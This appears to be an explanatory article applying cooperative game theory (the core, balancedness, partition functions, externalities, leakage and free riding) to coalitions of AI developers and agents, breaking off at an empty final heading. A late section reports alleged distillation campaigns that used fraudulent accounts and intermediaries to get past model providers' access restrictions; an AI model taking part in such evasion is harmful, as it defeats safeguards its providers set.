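# Coalition stability when AI agents and AI developers pool resources

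## What a stable coalition is

In game theory, a coalition is a group of players who act together and share the result. The players may be companies that develop AI, states, or AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision). They often have good reason to combine, because one holds data that another lacks or because none can afford alone the computing power for a model they all want. A coalition that shares data, computing power or trained models is a pool, and a pool is stable when no member or group of members would do better by leaving.

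In March 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA announced the Nemotron Coalition, in which eight AI developers, including Mistral AI, Perplexity and Thinking Machines Lab, would pool expertise, data and compute to build open models (NVIDIA, 2026). Mistral and NVIDIA were to develop the first base model on NVIDIA's cloud. Cursor would contribute evaluation datasets and LangChain its experience with agents, and all the members would keep building their own models and products. NVIDIA has since listed twelve partners. The company announced no minimum term and no penalty for leaving. What would keep the members together if two or three of them could do better as a smaller group?

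### What members can pool

A coalition's stability depends partly on what its members share. Computing power, or compute, behaves like an ordinary private good. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes it as rival, because nobody else can use a chip's capacity while one developer's job is taking it up, and excludable, because whoever holds the chip can cut other people off. Data and algorithms are different because, although an owner can keep them secret, anyone can copy them at almost no cost once they are published. Contracts and intellectual property law only partly prevent this, least of all across borders.

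Economists call a good non-rival when one person's use leaves just as much for everybody else. Data is non-rival, and in *On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges*, Song, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) see this as a potential source of much more joint value than ordinary trade creates. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) lists non-rivalry among the things economists have yet to build properly into their models of production.

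A trained model falls in between. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) treats a model's capability as non-rival, since use does not wear it out, but only partly excludable. A developer can keep the weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves) on its own servers and sell access. Someone could still steal the weights, or distill the model by training another one on its outputs. Running any copy takes chips, so even a stolen model is not free to use.

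These differences determine what a member keeps when it leaves. A lab that withdraws its ten thousand chips leaves the others without them, and its outside option, meaning what it would get by leaving, is roughly what it would have been had it never joined. A lab that leaves after a year of sharing data and weights may keep copies of everything shared, while the others keep copies of what it contributed. In the exchanges that Song and colleagues model, however, a member never sees another's records. It receives only gradients, the corrections to its own model that those records imply, so it has no dataset to pass on, though its model keeps what it has learned. The basic theory of coalitions takes outside options as fixed, so it fits pooled chips better than pooled weights.

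### What each group is worth

The starting point is the characteristic function, which gives every possible coalition S a value v(S), the total its members can secure by working together without anyone else. The coalition of all the players, N, is the grand coalition. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007), a survey of the field, points out that the function omits the strategies behind these totals and assumes that players outside S cannot change what S earns. That assumption is doubtful among competing AI developers. Writing the value as a single number also assumes that members can make side payments, which means they can divide the total in any proportion by transferring money, or something as good as money, among themselves. Labs might do this in cash, shares or compute credits.

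In a hypothetical example, three labs, A, B and C, each produce $1 billion of value a year alone, and all three together produce a total of $10 billion. We can compare two cases, one where any two labs together produce $6 billion and one where they produce $7 billion.

Both cases are superadditive, which means that two separate groups never lose by merging: v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) whenever S and T have no member in common. When two single labs merge, their combined value rises from 2 to 6 or 7. When a pair takes in the third lab, the combined value rises from 7 or 8 to 10. Full pooling therefore produces the most value in both cases. Shinoda and Funaki (2025), in *The Core and the Equal Division Core*, note that textbooks often assume that everyone will therefore pool, but they doubt this themselves, and the second case shows why.

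### The core

Suppose that the labs have pooled everything and someone proposes to give A 5, B 3 and C 2. If pairs are worth 6, B and C can make 6 on their own, and the proposal gives them 5 between them. They can leave, take 3.5 and 2.5, and both be better off. That makes B and C a blocking coalition. The core is the set of divisions that no coalition can block. Edgeworth described the idea in 1881 under the name "final settlements", and Gillies brought it into game theory in 1959. With side payments, a division x belongs to the core when it meets two conditions:

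- the shares add up to the value of the grand coalition: Σ xᵢ = v(N), summing over all players;
- every coalition S receives at least what it could make alone: Σ xᵢ ≥ v(S), summing over the members of S.

When each pair can get 6 on its own, such divisions are easy to find. A and B together get at least 6 exactly when C gets at most 4, and the same holds for the other two pairs. So any division of the 10 in which nobody gets more than 4 is in the core, including the equal split of 3⅓ each and a split of 4, 4 and 2.

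With pairs at 7, a stable division would have to satisfy all of these:

x_A + x_B ≥ 7
x_A + x_C ≥ 7
x_B + x_C ≥ 7

Each lab appears twice, so adding the three inequalities gives 2(x_A + x_B + x_C) ≥ 21. Satisfying every pair would take at least 10.5, but the labs have only 10, so the core is empty. The core is empty whenever each pair is worth more than 6⅔, two thirds of the total.

Suppose A and B leave the equal split and take 3.5 each, which drops C to 1. C then offers A a partnership in which A gets 4 and C keeps 3. B now has only 1, and can win C over by offering 3.5. At any point, all three can gain by returning to the full pool. For instance, when A has 4, B has 1 and C has 3, they might move to 4.5, 2 and 3.5. But B and C then hold 5.5 between them and can make 7 as a pair, so the pool breaks up again.

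This is a more demanding test than Nash equilibrium, which requires only that no single player gain by changing course alone. The equal split is a Nash equilibrium even when a pair is worth 7, because a lab that leaves by itself falls from 3⅓ to 1. The full pool is still unstable, because two labs can gain by leaving together. Staying apart is also a Nash equilibrium for the three labs, since none of them can form a pool alone.

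Efficiency, on the other hand, is too weak to guarantee stability. It requires only that the total be as large as possible, so a division of 8, 1 and 1 is efficient even though B and C would block it. Fairness is also distinct from stability. The Shapley value, a common standard of fair division, pays each player the average of what it adds to the groups it could join, which is 3⅓ each for three identical labs. That division is in the core when pairs are worth 6, but so is a division of 4, 4 and 2, which few people would call fair to the third lab.

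One extra unit for the pairs does so much damage because it changes how much each newcomer adds. With pairs worth 7, the second lab to join adds 6 and the third adds only 3. With pairs worth 6, they add 5 and 4. If pairs were worth 5, they would add 4 and 5, and the game would be convex, meaning that a newcomer adds at least as much to a large group as to a small one inside it. Shapley (1965) proved in *Notes on N-Person Games VII* that convex games have an especially regular core, with the Shapley value at its centre of gravity. A pool is therefore stable when late joiners bring something that multiplies what is already there, but at risk when the third or fourth partner brings mostly more of the same.

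### The Bondareva–Shapley theorem

For three identical labs, adding up what the pairs could earn on their own is enough to show whether a stable split exists. Bondareva (1963) and, independently, Shapley (1967), in *On balanced sets and cores*, found a test that works for any finite number of players who can make side payments.

Serrano explains it in terms of time-sharing. Imagine that each player divides its time among several coalitions, and that all the members of a coalition give it the same fraction of their time. The core is nonempty exactly when no such part-time scheme is worth more than the grand coalition. *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (2025) gives the condition in symbols. Attach to each coalition S a weight λ(S) ≥ 0, so that for every player the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. The core is nonempty if and only if, for every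 such set of weights,

Σ λ(S) · v(S) ≤ v(N).

A game that meets this condition is balanced. For the three labs there are only a few schemes to compare with the full pool's 10:

| Scheme | Weight on each coalition | Worth if pairs make 6 | Worth if pairs make 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every lab alone | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| One pair, one lab alone | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| All three pairs, part-time | ½ | 9 | 10.5 |

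Superadditivity takes care of the schemes in which groups do not overlap. It offers no protection against the last row, where every lab has a foot in two partnerships. *On the Set of Balanced Games* (2025) puts the general point this way: balanced collections extend the notion of a partition, and since the minimal ones are finite in number, checking a game comes down to a finite list of inequalities. (The list lengthens very quickly as players join.)

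Bondareva's proof uses linear programming. The first problem is to find the smallest total payout that would satisfy every coalition. Its dual, which has the same optimal value, is to find the part-time scheme with the highest worth. For the labs with pairs at 7, both problems give 10.5, so the pool is 0.5 short of what it needs to keep everyone in. *On the Nonemptiness of the Core* (2026) derives the same theorem from a version of the fundamental theorem of asset pricing, a result from finance. Scarf showed in 1967 that a suitably adapted form of balance is still enough for a core to exist when players cannot make side payments. In that case, a core may also exist without it.

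The core can be empty only if time-sharing would not work in practice. If the three labs could run three half-time partnerships, each worth half of 7, the full pool could organise itself that way and earn 10.5. Its value is only 10, so it cannot. Perhaps half the chips and half the staff do not produce half of a useful model, because a training run needs a minimum scale.

The problem tends to disappear when resources divide smoothly. Shapley and Martin Shubik studied games that arise from an exchange economy in which the traders' utility, measured in money, is continuous and concave, so each further unit of a good is worth no more to them than the last. They found that these are exactly the games in which the whole group and every subgroup has a core. Labs that only traded chip-hours with diminishing returns should therefore be able to find a stable division.

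Song and colleagues prove a similar result for data exchange without side payments. In their model, each participant gains from the data it receives and loses from the data it shares. If the gains are concave and the losses are convex (each further share adds at least as much loss as the one before), there is always an exchange that no group would abandon. The proof uses the balancing weights to average the exchanges that smaller groups would make among themselves, and shows that the average leaves everyone at least as well off.

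Without those conditions, the result can fail even with three participants. In one example, a dataset is useless to its recipient until nearly all of it has arrived, and sharing with both other participants at once is very burdensome. If nobody shares, two participants gain by starting to. Once two are exchanging data, one of them prefers the third participant as a partner. If all three pass data around in a circle, one of them loses more than it gains and quits.

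It is uncertain how far AI developers meet these conditions. Song and colleagues cite evidence that the accuracy of neural networks is a concave function of their data, which favours stability when a pool improves its members' models gradually. The evidence gives less support for stability when a pool aims to cross a threshold that no member could cross alone. Convex costs seem even more doubtful among rivals, because the first disclosure of a trade secret may do most of the harm.

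### What an empty core predicts

Serrano reads an empty core as a sign of strong instability because, for any proposal to the grand coalition, some group can do better on its own. Players who stay free to leave therefore cannot reach a settled division. Some cooperation is still very likely, since any two labs can raise their combined payoff from 2 to 7 by working together. The theory does not predict who will cooperate with whom, or for how long.

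In 1981, Aivazian and Callen challenged Coase's view that parties who can bargain without cost will reach the most productive outcome. Their example has two polluting factories, A and B, and a laundry, C. Alone, the firms earn $3,000, $8,000 and $24,000. A and B together can earn $15,000, A and C $31,000, and B and C $36,000. The best outcome, a combined $40,000, requires the laundry to pay both factories to close. But giving every pair at least what it could earn on its own would take $41,000, half the sum of the pairs' earnings. The core is therefore empty, and Aivazian and Callen predicted "endless recontracting".

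In *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, Coase accepted the arithmetic but disputed the prediction. He worked through six rounds of the cycle and found that the firms' average earnings settle at about $4,333, $9,333 and $25,333. All three would earn more under a three-way deal that paid $4,750, $9,750 and $25,500, so each has a reason to want the cycle stopped. Coase suggested they could stop it with a contract under which each factory would owe the laundry $10,000 for every period in which it reopened, and the laundry would owe $20,000 per period to any firm it left out by making a two-party deal. Nobody would then gain by breaking the agreement. He observed that the contracts in the cycling story were peculiar because the parties could drop them at will.

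The penalty need not be large. TU Dresden's lecture notes *Cooperative Games* (2026) describe two standard remedies: a fine for leaving the grand coalition and a subsidy for staying in it. For the three labs with pairs at 7, a fine of ⅓ on any group that leaves would make the equal split stable, and so would an outside subsidy of 0.5 to the pool. Someone has to collect the fine or pay the subsidy. Companies under one legal system can go to court. States mostly have no such authority above them, and AI agents have one only if the people who run them provide it. Without such an authority, an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that keeping it must be in each party's interest even when no one can compel them to.

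Shinoda and Funaki had students at Waseda University bargain in groups of three, with up to five minutes to agree on who would join together and how to split the proceeds. The grand coalition was always worth 120, and half of the games had an empty core. The grand coalition formed in 82 of 600 groups when the core was empty and in 285 of 600 when it was not. Most of the other groups formed a pair, and very few ended without a deal.

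The contrast overstates the effect of an empty core by itself. In four of the five empty-core games, the best pair was also worth 120, so the third player added nothing to it. In the fifth, the pairs were worth 100, 90 and 70, and all three players joined in 26 of 120 groups. In the most similar game with a core, the weakest pair was worth 50 instead of 70 and exactly one division was stable. All three joined in 31 of 120 groups. The game with the largest core was the only one in which all three usually joined, doing so in 109 of 120 groups. So the size of the core seems to matter more than whether one exists. Groups with a chat window also formed the grand coalition more often.

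In this experiment, nobody could back out once the members of a coalition had accepted an agreement. When two players signed first, the third got nothing from that round. Coase's remedy, a binding contract, likewise protects whichever deal the parties sign, and when the core is empty that may well be a deal between only two of three labs.

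## How the outcome depends on what outsiders do

The characteristic function gives each group S a single value, v(S), regardless of what everyone else does. Suppose that three labs, A, B and C, have agreed to test their models for longer before release, and that A then quits. If B and C also give up the agreement, A faces the same competition as it did before the agreement. If they keep to it, A has two slower rivals and can take some of their customers. A's outside option therefore depends on what B and C do next, so a single value for A alone cannot represent it.

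### The partition function

In 1963, Thrall and Lucas replaced the characteristic function with a partition function. A partition π is a full list of who works with whom, such as {AB, C}, and v(S, π) is what coalition S earns when the players group themselves this way. In *Coalition Formation* (2013), Ray and Vohra explain how to derive these values from an ordinary game. The members of each coalition coordinate fully, each coalition chooses its best response to the others, and the equilibrium payoffs are the values.

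An externality is the effect of a coalition on players outside it. *An Almost Ideal Sharing Scheme for Coalition Games with Externalities* (Eyckmans and Finus, 2009) defines externalities as positive if, whenever a coalition takes in another member, none of the remaining outsiders loses and at least one gains. They are negative if none gains and at least one loses.

For the three labs, take the case where a pair makes 6 and all three make 10, but let the pair's agreement benefit the lab outside it:

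| Who works together | Members' total | Lab left outside |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 1 each |
| Two labs | 6 | 4 |
| All three | 10 | – |

A lab deciding whether to leave the full coalition has to guess whether the other two will carry on without it. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, list the standard assumptions:

- Alpha, from Aumann (1959): the others do whatever hurts the leavers most. (Beta, a close variant, lets the leavers choose their best reply to whatever the others do.)
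- Gamma, from Hart and Kurz (1983): the others break up and each acts alone. Tulkens and Chander (1997), in *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, applied a version of it to countries whose pollution crosses borders.
- Delta, also from Hart and Kurz: the others stay together as one coalition.

Under gamma, a lab that leaves on its own expects 1 and a pair that leaves expects 6, as before, so the equal split of 3⅓ each is still in the core. Under delta, a lab that leaves on its own expects 4. The three labs would therefore need a total of 12 to stay, but they have only 10 to divide, so the core is empty. The results differ only because the labs expect different responses from those they leave behind, since the payoffs are the same in both calculations.

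In this example the labs make 10 in total whether or not A leaves, so A's departure redistributes value without destroying any. But the core under delta would still be empty if the full coalition made 11. Eyckmans and Finus stress that even when every enlargement raises the combined payoff of those who take part in it, the reward for staying outside can be even larger.

*Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* (2024) has a similar result for a game among producing firms. The core is never empty under gamma, but it is empty under delta when there are enough firms, or when there are more than two and their production costs are similar enough.

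A lab may also be unsure whether the others will stay together. If A thinks that B and C will do so with probability p, it expects 1 + 3p from leaving and prefers its equal share as long as p is at most 7/9. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos prove a general result for identical players and positive externalities. With three players, the equal split is in the core if a lone leaver thinks it unlikely enough that the other two will stay together. The result extends to larger games if potential leavers think the others are less likely to form a few large blocs as the number of players grows. This assumption is plausible because coordination gets harder with more players, but the result is less reassuring for an industry with only four or five leading developers.

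### Which expectation is reasonable

Stability is easy to find under alpha because members who consider leaving expect the worst from everyone else. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023), a paper on systems of software agents, notes that alpha and beta are known to produce large cores. It adds that researchers in that field had done little work on stability with externalities. AI agents that compete for the same chips or customers would constantly affect one another in this way. Ray and Vohra find alpha's pessimism hard to justify. Firms thinking of forming a cartel have no reason to fear that everyone else will flood the market and drive profits to zero, since the others would lose their own profits too.

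Gamma and delta are less extreme, but they also settle the others' behaviour by assumption. Ray and Vohra call working out that behaviour from the others' own interests the prediction problem. Their 1997 solution, equilibrium binding agreements, starts with everybody alone and works up to larger coalitions. A break-up counts as a threat only if the resulting arrangement would itself last. Once A has left, B and C earn 3 each together and 1 each apart, so they stay together. A can therefore rely on getting 4, and the full coalition fails.

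The same reasoning can also keep a full coalition together. Ray and Vohra's standard example is a market with a linear demand curve, where identical firms choose how much to produce. Each independent seller, whether a firm or a cartel, earns a profit proportional to 1/(m + 1)², where m is the number of independent sellers. In convenient units, three separate firms earn 9 each. If two of them form a cartel, the cartel earns 16 and so does the firm outside. All three together earn 36, or 12 each. A firm that left the full cartel would earn 16 if the other two stayed together, but they would then have 8 each and could get 9 by separating. The firm that left would also end up with 9, so it does better to stay. Externalities are positive here too, but this time the remaining firms would rather separate than continue as a pair.

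*The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation* (Chander, 2003) defends gamma for coalitions that can freely merge or break apart and that care about where they finally end up. Among the labs, B and C might dissolve their partnership to bring A back. A would fall from 4 to 1 and might return, which would give B and C 3⅓ each instead of 3. But B and C would each lose 2 for every period they stayed apart and gain only ⅓ per period after A returned. It would take six periods of restored cooperation to make up for one period of separation, and A might hold out in the hope that they would give in. This threat does not look very credible in AI, where a few months can change who leads.

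Leavers may also be short-sighted. *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* (2025) studies players who do not try to anticipate how others will respond. A short-sighted lab sees that B and C are still together on the day it leaves, so it expects to get 4. The members can address this by writing into the agreement that it lapses if anyone leaves. That would make the gamma assumption hold, provided B and C did not then sign a new agreement.

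### When coalitions help or harm outsiders

Whether a leaver hopes that the others will stay together depends on the sign of the externality. Currarini (2002), in *Stable Organizations with Externalities*, sets out the four combinations:

| | The others stay together | The others break up |
|---|---|---|
| Coalitions help outsiders | Strong incentive to leave | Weak incentive to leave |
| Coalitions harm outsiders | Weak incentive to leave | Strong incentive to leave |

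Currarini concludes that when coalitions help outsiders, members have the least reason to leave a group with just enough links to connect them, because a departure may break up the rest. When coalitions harm outsiders, members should all be linked to one another, so that anyone who leaves faces an intact rival. A safety pact might therefore be more stable if it depended on every member, while a commercial pool might be more stable if it could easily continue after losing any one of them.

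Sang-Seung Yi showed in 1997 that coalition problems can usefully be sorted by the sign of the externality, meaning whether a coalition helps or harms outsiders. If it helps them, staying out is attractive, and Eyckmans and Finus report that stable coalitions tend to be small. But they can still include most of the players. In Bloch's *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division* (1996), players propose coalitions in turn, and a coalition that has formed can neither admit new members nor break up. When the players are firms that could form a cartel, the early movers commit to staying out until just enough firms remain to form the smallest profitable cartel, which contains at least four fifths of the industry. With ten firms, the cartel has nine members, and the one firm outside earns as much as all nine together. The number of players who stay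 out thus depends on how many members a coalition needs before cooperation benefits them, and the same applies to a safety pact.

If a coalition harms outsiders, they want to join it. Eyckmans and Finus, citing Maskin, say that everyone then typically ends up in a single coalition. But this depends on the members letting outsiders in.

### Open and exclusive membership

Under open membership, anyone who accepts a coalition's terms may join. Under exclusive membership, the members decide whom to admit.

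Suppose labs A, B and C pool chips to beat their rivals. Any two labs together make 7 and the lab they leave out makes ½, while all three together make 10. Every pool divides its proceeds equally. A and B get 3½ each without C and 3⅓ each with it, so they would rather leave it out. C would much rather join, since it would get only ½ outside the pool. A and B keep C out under exclusive membership. Under open membership, C joins, and they can't exclude it by starting another pool because C can join that one too.

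If the labs could divide the proceeds unequally, C might be able to join by accepting a smaller share. All three labs together make 10, compared with 7½ when C is outside, so giving 3.7 each to A and B and 2.6 to C would leave every lab better off. But the pool would still be unstable, because B and C would have 6.3 between them and could make 7 as a pair, which would restart the cycle of offers.

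Competitors that pool data face the same problem. Song and colleagues modeled data exchange without externalities and suspected that core stability was unlikely to hold if externalities were added. In *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets*, Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) found that stability depends on the customers. In their model, firms train predictive models on shared data, and each firm's market share rises with its own accuracy and falls with its rivals'. A group that leaves expects the remaining firms to share all their data with each other. This is also the most those firms can hurt the group by sharing data, so in this model the worst case is the same as the case where the others stay together.

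In an example with three identical firms, all customers go to the most accurate firm. A full exchange gives each firm a third of the market, but two firms that exclude the third get half each, and their arrangement is stable. If less accurate firms also keep some customers, the excluded firm can offer one of the pair all of its data and ask for only a little in return. Both firms in this deal gain, so the original pair breaks up. Tang and colleagues show that a stable exchange exists again if every coalition must divide its revenue equally, because a firm that is already doing well then has less reason to accept a lopsided deal.

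The right to refuse members can be useful even when coalitions help outsiders. *Membership Rules and Stability of Coalition Structures in Positive Externality Games* (Finus and Rundshagen, 2009) finds that in these cases agreements are easier to sustain under exclusive membership than under open membership, and easier still when forming a coalition requires a higher degree of consensus. Exclusive membership lets existing members keep out newcomers who would upset an arrangement they are content with, though it does not stop members from leaving.

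### Sorting AI pools by their effect on outsiders

A pact to slow down or test more carefully mostly helps outsiders. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that faster development by one actor raises the risks for everybody, and that restraint gives a first-mover advantage to any competitor that does not hold back. A lab outside the pact therefore gets both a safer world and a chance to take the lead. States outside a pact between other states would be in much the same position.

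A pool of chips or capabilities used for competition harms rival developers, who then face a stronger opponent. Rivals therefore have a reason to join, and members may have a reason to exclude them, so an incumbent coalition could keep entrants out of the market. A merger between two developers helps their rivals if the merged company raises prices and harms them if it builds a better model. The Nemotron Coalition, which NVIDIA set up to build open models, helps any company that wants to build on those models, member or not, and probably hurts companies that sell access to closed ones. Under Eyckmans and Finus's strict definition, a coalition with such mixed effects counts as neither positive nor negative.

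A pact that slows its members down and also shares research among them is harder to classify, because the slowdown helps an outside lab but the shared research strengthens its rivals. In the earlier example, a pair of labs makes 6 and the outsider makes 4. Suppose the members now share research as well, and that for simplicity this only lowers the outsider's payoff, to 3. The outsider is still better off than with no pact, when it would get 1. But it would get 3⅓ as an equal member, so a member would now lose by leaving, even if the other two stayed together. If the outsider's payoff is between 1 and 3⅓, the pact both helps outsiders and keeps its members. Below 1, the pact harms outsiders, and the question becomes whether the members will admit them.

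Shared research can hold a safety pact together without making it a threat to everyone else. In practice the research would also be valuable to the members, which would widen the range of cases where this works, but it might also speed up their development. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) includes both effects in its model of a race between developers. The longer a developer spends on safety research before deployment, the better the chance that deployment goes well, and if it goes badly, the follower bears the same loss as the leader. When two developers make a deal, each one's value rises by ½(k − 1) times their combined value, where k > 1 measures how well they complement each other. If both start at 10 and k is 1.2, each rises to 12.

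Developers in this model deploy when their value crosses a threshold. If the threshold doesn't change, a deal that raises their value leads them to deploy sooner. A pact to share capability research would therefore need a separate commitment to wait, or the sharing could undo the slowdown meant to help outsiders. Sharing methods for testing and securing models seems less likely to have this effect.

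The range also depends on the research benefiting only the pact's members. *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers* studies firms whose joint research partly benefits outsiders. When these spillovers are large, exclusive membership leads to more concentrated groupings and more investment in research than open membership does. Under either rule, free riding usually keeps the firms from all joining together. If the labs' shared research also partly benefited the outsider, the outsider's payoff would rise from 3 back towards 4, and above 3⅓ a lab would again gain by leaving.

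## Leakage, distillation and free riding inside a pool

A pool's research can spread to labs that have left it and to labs that never joined. Suppose labs A and B agree to share their models and training methods, and invite lab C to join. C might join but hold back its best work. It might share everything, learn what it can and then leave. Or it might refuse to join and copy the members' models from outside. Each of these makes pooling less attractive to A and B, but the remedies differ. A penalty for leaving doesn't stop a member from staying and contributing little, and the pool's rules don't bind an outsider.

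### Members that contribute little

In a simple model, three labs each have one unit of capability, and a group's value is the square of its combined capability. One lab alone has a value of 1, two together have 4, and all three have 9, or 3 each if they split it equally. The first lab to join adds 1, the second adds 3 and the third adds 5, so the game is convex and its core is not empty.

Now suppose that contributing lowers each lab's payoff by 2, through staff time and lost secrecy. If everyone contributes, each lab is left with 1. But C's unit raises the pool's value from 4 to 9, and under an equal split C gets only a third of the increase, or 1⅔. That is less than the 2 it gives up, so C does better by holding back. A and B are in the same position, and once one lab holds back, the others have even less reason to contribute, because each unit adds less to a smaller pool. When the labs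 decide separately, nobody contributes and the pool is worth nothing.

The core leaves out free riding because v(S) assumes that every member of S does its part. One remedy is to pay members according to what they contribute, but this requires measuring their contributions. Chip-hours are easy to count, but it is much harder to tell whether a lab has shared its best training method or its second best.

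*Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (Kamien, Muller and Zang, 1992) models firms that do research together and then compete to sell their products. In the model, firms that share all their results but set their research budgets separately make less progress than firms that work independently, and charge higher prices. Each firm cuts its research spending because its rivals will benefit from whatever it finds. Firms that share results and also set their budgets jointly make higher profits and charge lower prices than independent firms. An AI pool would likewise have to agree on how much each member contributes, as well as what it may take out.

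### How leakage empties the core

A pool whose members all contribute can still fail if members can leave and take what they have learned with them. Leakage is the part of a pool's capability that leavers or outsiders can keep or copy. In the three-lab model, let L be the share of the remaining labs' capability that a departing group keeps. A departing group of s labs then has a capability of s + L(3 − s), and its value is the square of its capability. Assume for now that nobody punishes the leavers and that the remaining labs do not react.

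| Leakage L | One lab leaves (stays for 3) | Two labs leave (stay for 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 1.96 | 4.84 |
| 0.4 | 3.24 | 5.76 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 |

If a leaver keeps a fraction L of what the others brought, a lab that leaves alone gets (1 + 2L)². This is more than its equal share of 3 once L passes (√3 − 1)/2, or about 0.37. Two labs leaving together gain only once L passes about 0.45. Dividing the 9 unequally doesn't help, because each lab needs at least (1 + 2L)² to stay. When L is above about 0.37, these amounts add up to more than 9, so the core is empty.

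Larger pools tolerate less leakage, because a member who leaves has more to take away. With n labs, the equal share is n, a single leaver gets (1 + (n − 1)L)², and the threshold is 1/(1 + √n), which is a third for four labs and a quarter for nine. The threshold also depends on how much the labs gain by combining. Three labs could tolerate leakage of up to 0.54 if value rose with the cube of capability, but any leakage would break the pool if value were proportional to capability.

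The model assumes that labs can all sell the same capability without competing, so if L is 1, three labs that copy everything and separate make 9 each, or 27 in total. That assumption might hold for labs in different markets, such as medicine and robotics, which could sensibly pool once, take copies and separate. Rivals, however, would cut into one another's sales. If competition from the remaining labs reduces a leaver's value by a quarter, the threshold rises to 0.5. If it reduces that value by two thirds, even a lab that has copied everything gets only 3 by leaving, so leakage never breaks the pool.

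Pooling chips also makes leaving less attractive. A lab can't copy a chip, so if chips make up half of each lab's contribution, a lab that leaves can copy only the other half of what its partners contributed. It would have to keep 73% of their shared knowledge, instead of 37%, to benefit from leaving.

### Spillovers and learning races

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models research leakage between two firms that first choose how much research to do on cutting their production costs and then compete. A share β of each firm's cost reduction also reaches its rival. The rival gains from its own lower costs but loses from its competitor's lower costs, and the net effect on its output is proportional to 2β − 1. When β is above ½, research helps the rival on balance, so firms that choose their research jointly do more of it than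 firms that choose separately. When β is below ½, they do less.

This means labs have more to gain from agreeing on how much research to do if knowledge will spread anyway. But the three-lab pool breaks up because a lab can take what it has learned and quit, and neither firm in the model can do that.

Hamel (1991), in *Competition for Competence and Inter-Partner Learning Within International Strategic Alliances*, analysed nine business alliances and found that some partners were much better at learning than others, which shifted the bargaining power between them. He also doubted that an alliance's lifespan was a good measure of its success. A company may leave because it already has what it wanted from the alliance.

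The shift in bargaining power appears in the three-lab model too. Suppose a departing A can keep half of what the others share, a departing B or C can keep only a fifth, and a departing pair keeps as much as its better learner would. A would get 4 by leaving alone, while B or C would get 1.96. The pool can survive only if A gets between 4 and 4.16 of the total of 9.

Khanna, Gulati and Nohria (1998), in *The Dynamics of Learning Alliances*, distinguish common benefits, which partners earn from the alliance's own work, from private benefits, which one partner earns by applying what it has learned to the rest of its business. The larger the private benefits are relative to the common ones, the more each partner wants to learn faster than the others and leave first. AI developers that share methods for training general-purpose models seem prone to such a race, because a better training method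 is useful for nearly everything each of them sells.

### The evidence on distillation

An outsider that can copy enough has the same reason to stay out of a pool as a member has to leave it. If A and B pool and C can copy a share L of their two units, C makes (1 + 2L)² without joining. When L is above the same threshold of 0.37, C earns more outside the pool than it would from an equal share inside. Copying also changes the sign of the externality, because a commercial pool that would otherwise harm its rivals partly helps those that can copy from it.

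Developers routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones, which is often legitimate. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, and said that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

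Later figures were larger. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* cites a further 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba-affiliated operators over about six weeks from April 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed over 151 million to Alibaba between May and July. The periods overlap, so the two totals should not be added. All these counts come from Anthropic, which is also the accuser.

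US officials had already made similar accusations when the NSA, CISA and FBI published more detailed ones on September 8. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024, using intermediaries to get around the providers' restrictions. The agencies called this the core of the companies' development strategy and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

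The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025, and R1 came out in January 2025. This inconsistency doesn't refute the general charge, but it is a reason to be cautious about the details.

China rejected the accusations. A foreign ministry spokesperson credited the country's progress to its own technological strength (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, said that some US firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese developers (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

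Establishing how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from copying is harder than establishing whether they copied. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reports that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. A US official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and also credited advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. SCSP cautions that benchmark scores cannot separate the effects of distillation from those of other advances.

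The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), reported that Z.AI had missed its November target for its next flagship model. A single anonymous source familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. If the source is right, Z.AI had been getting something from distillation that it could not quickly replace.

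### How far behind the copies are

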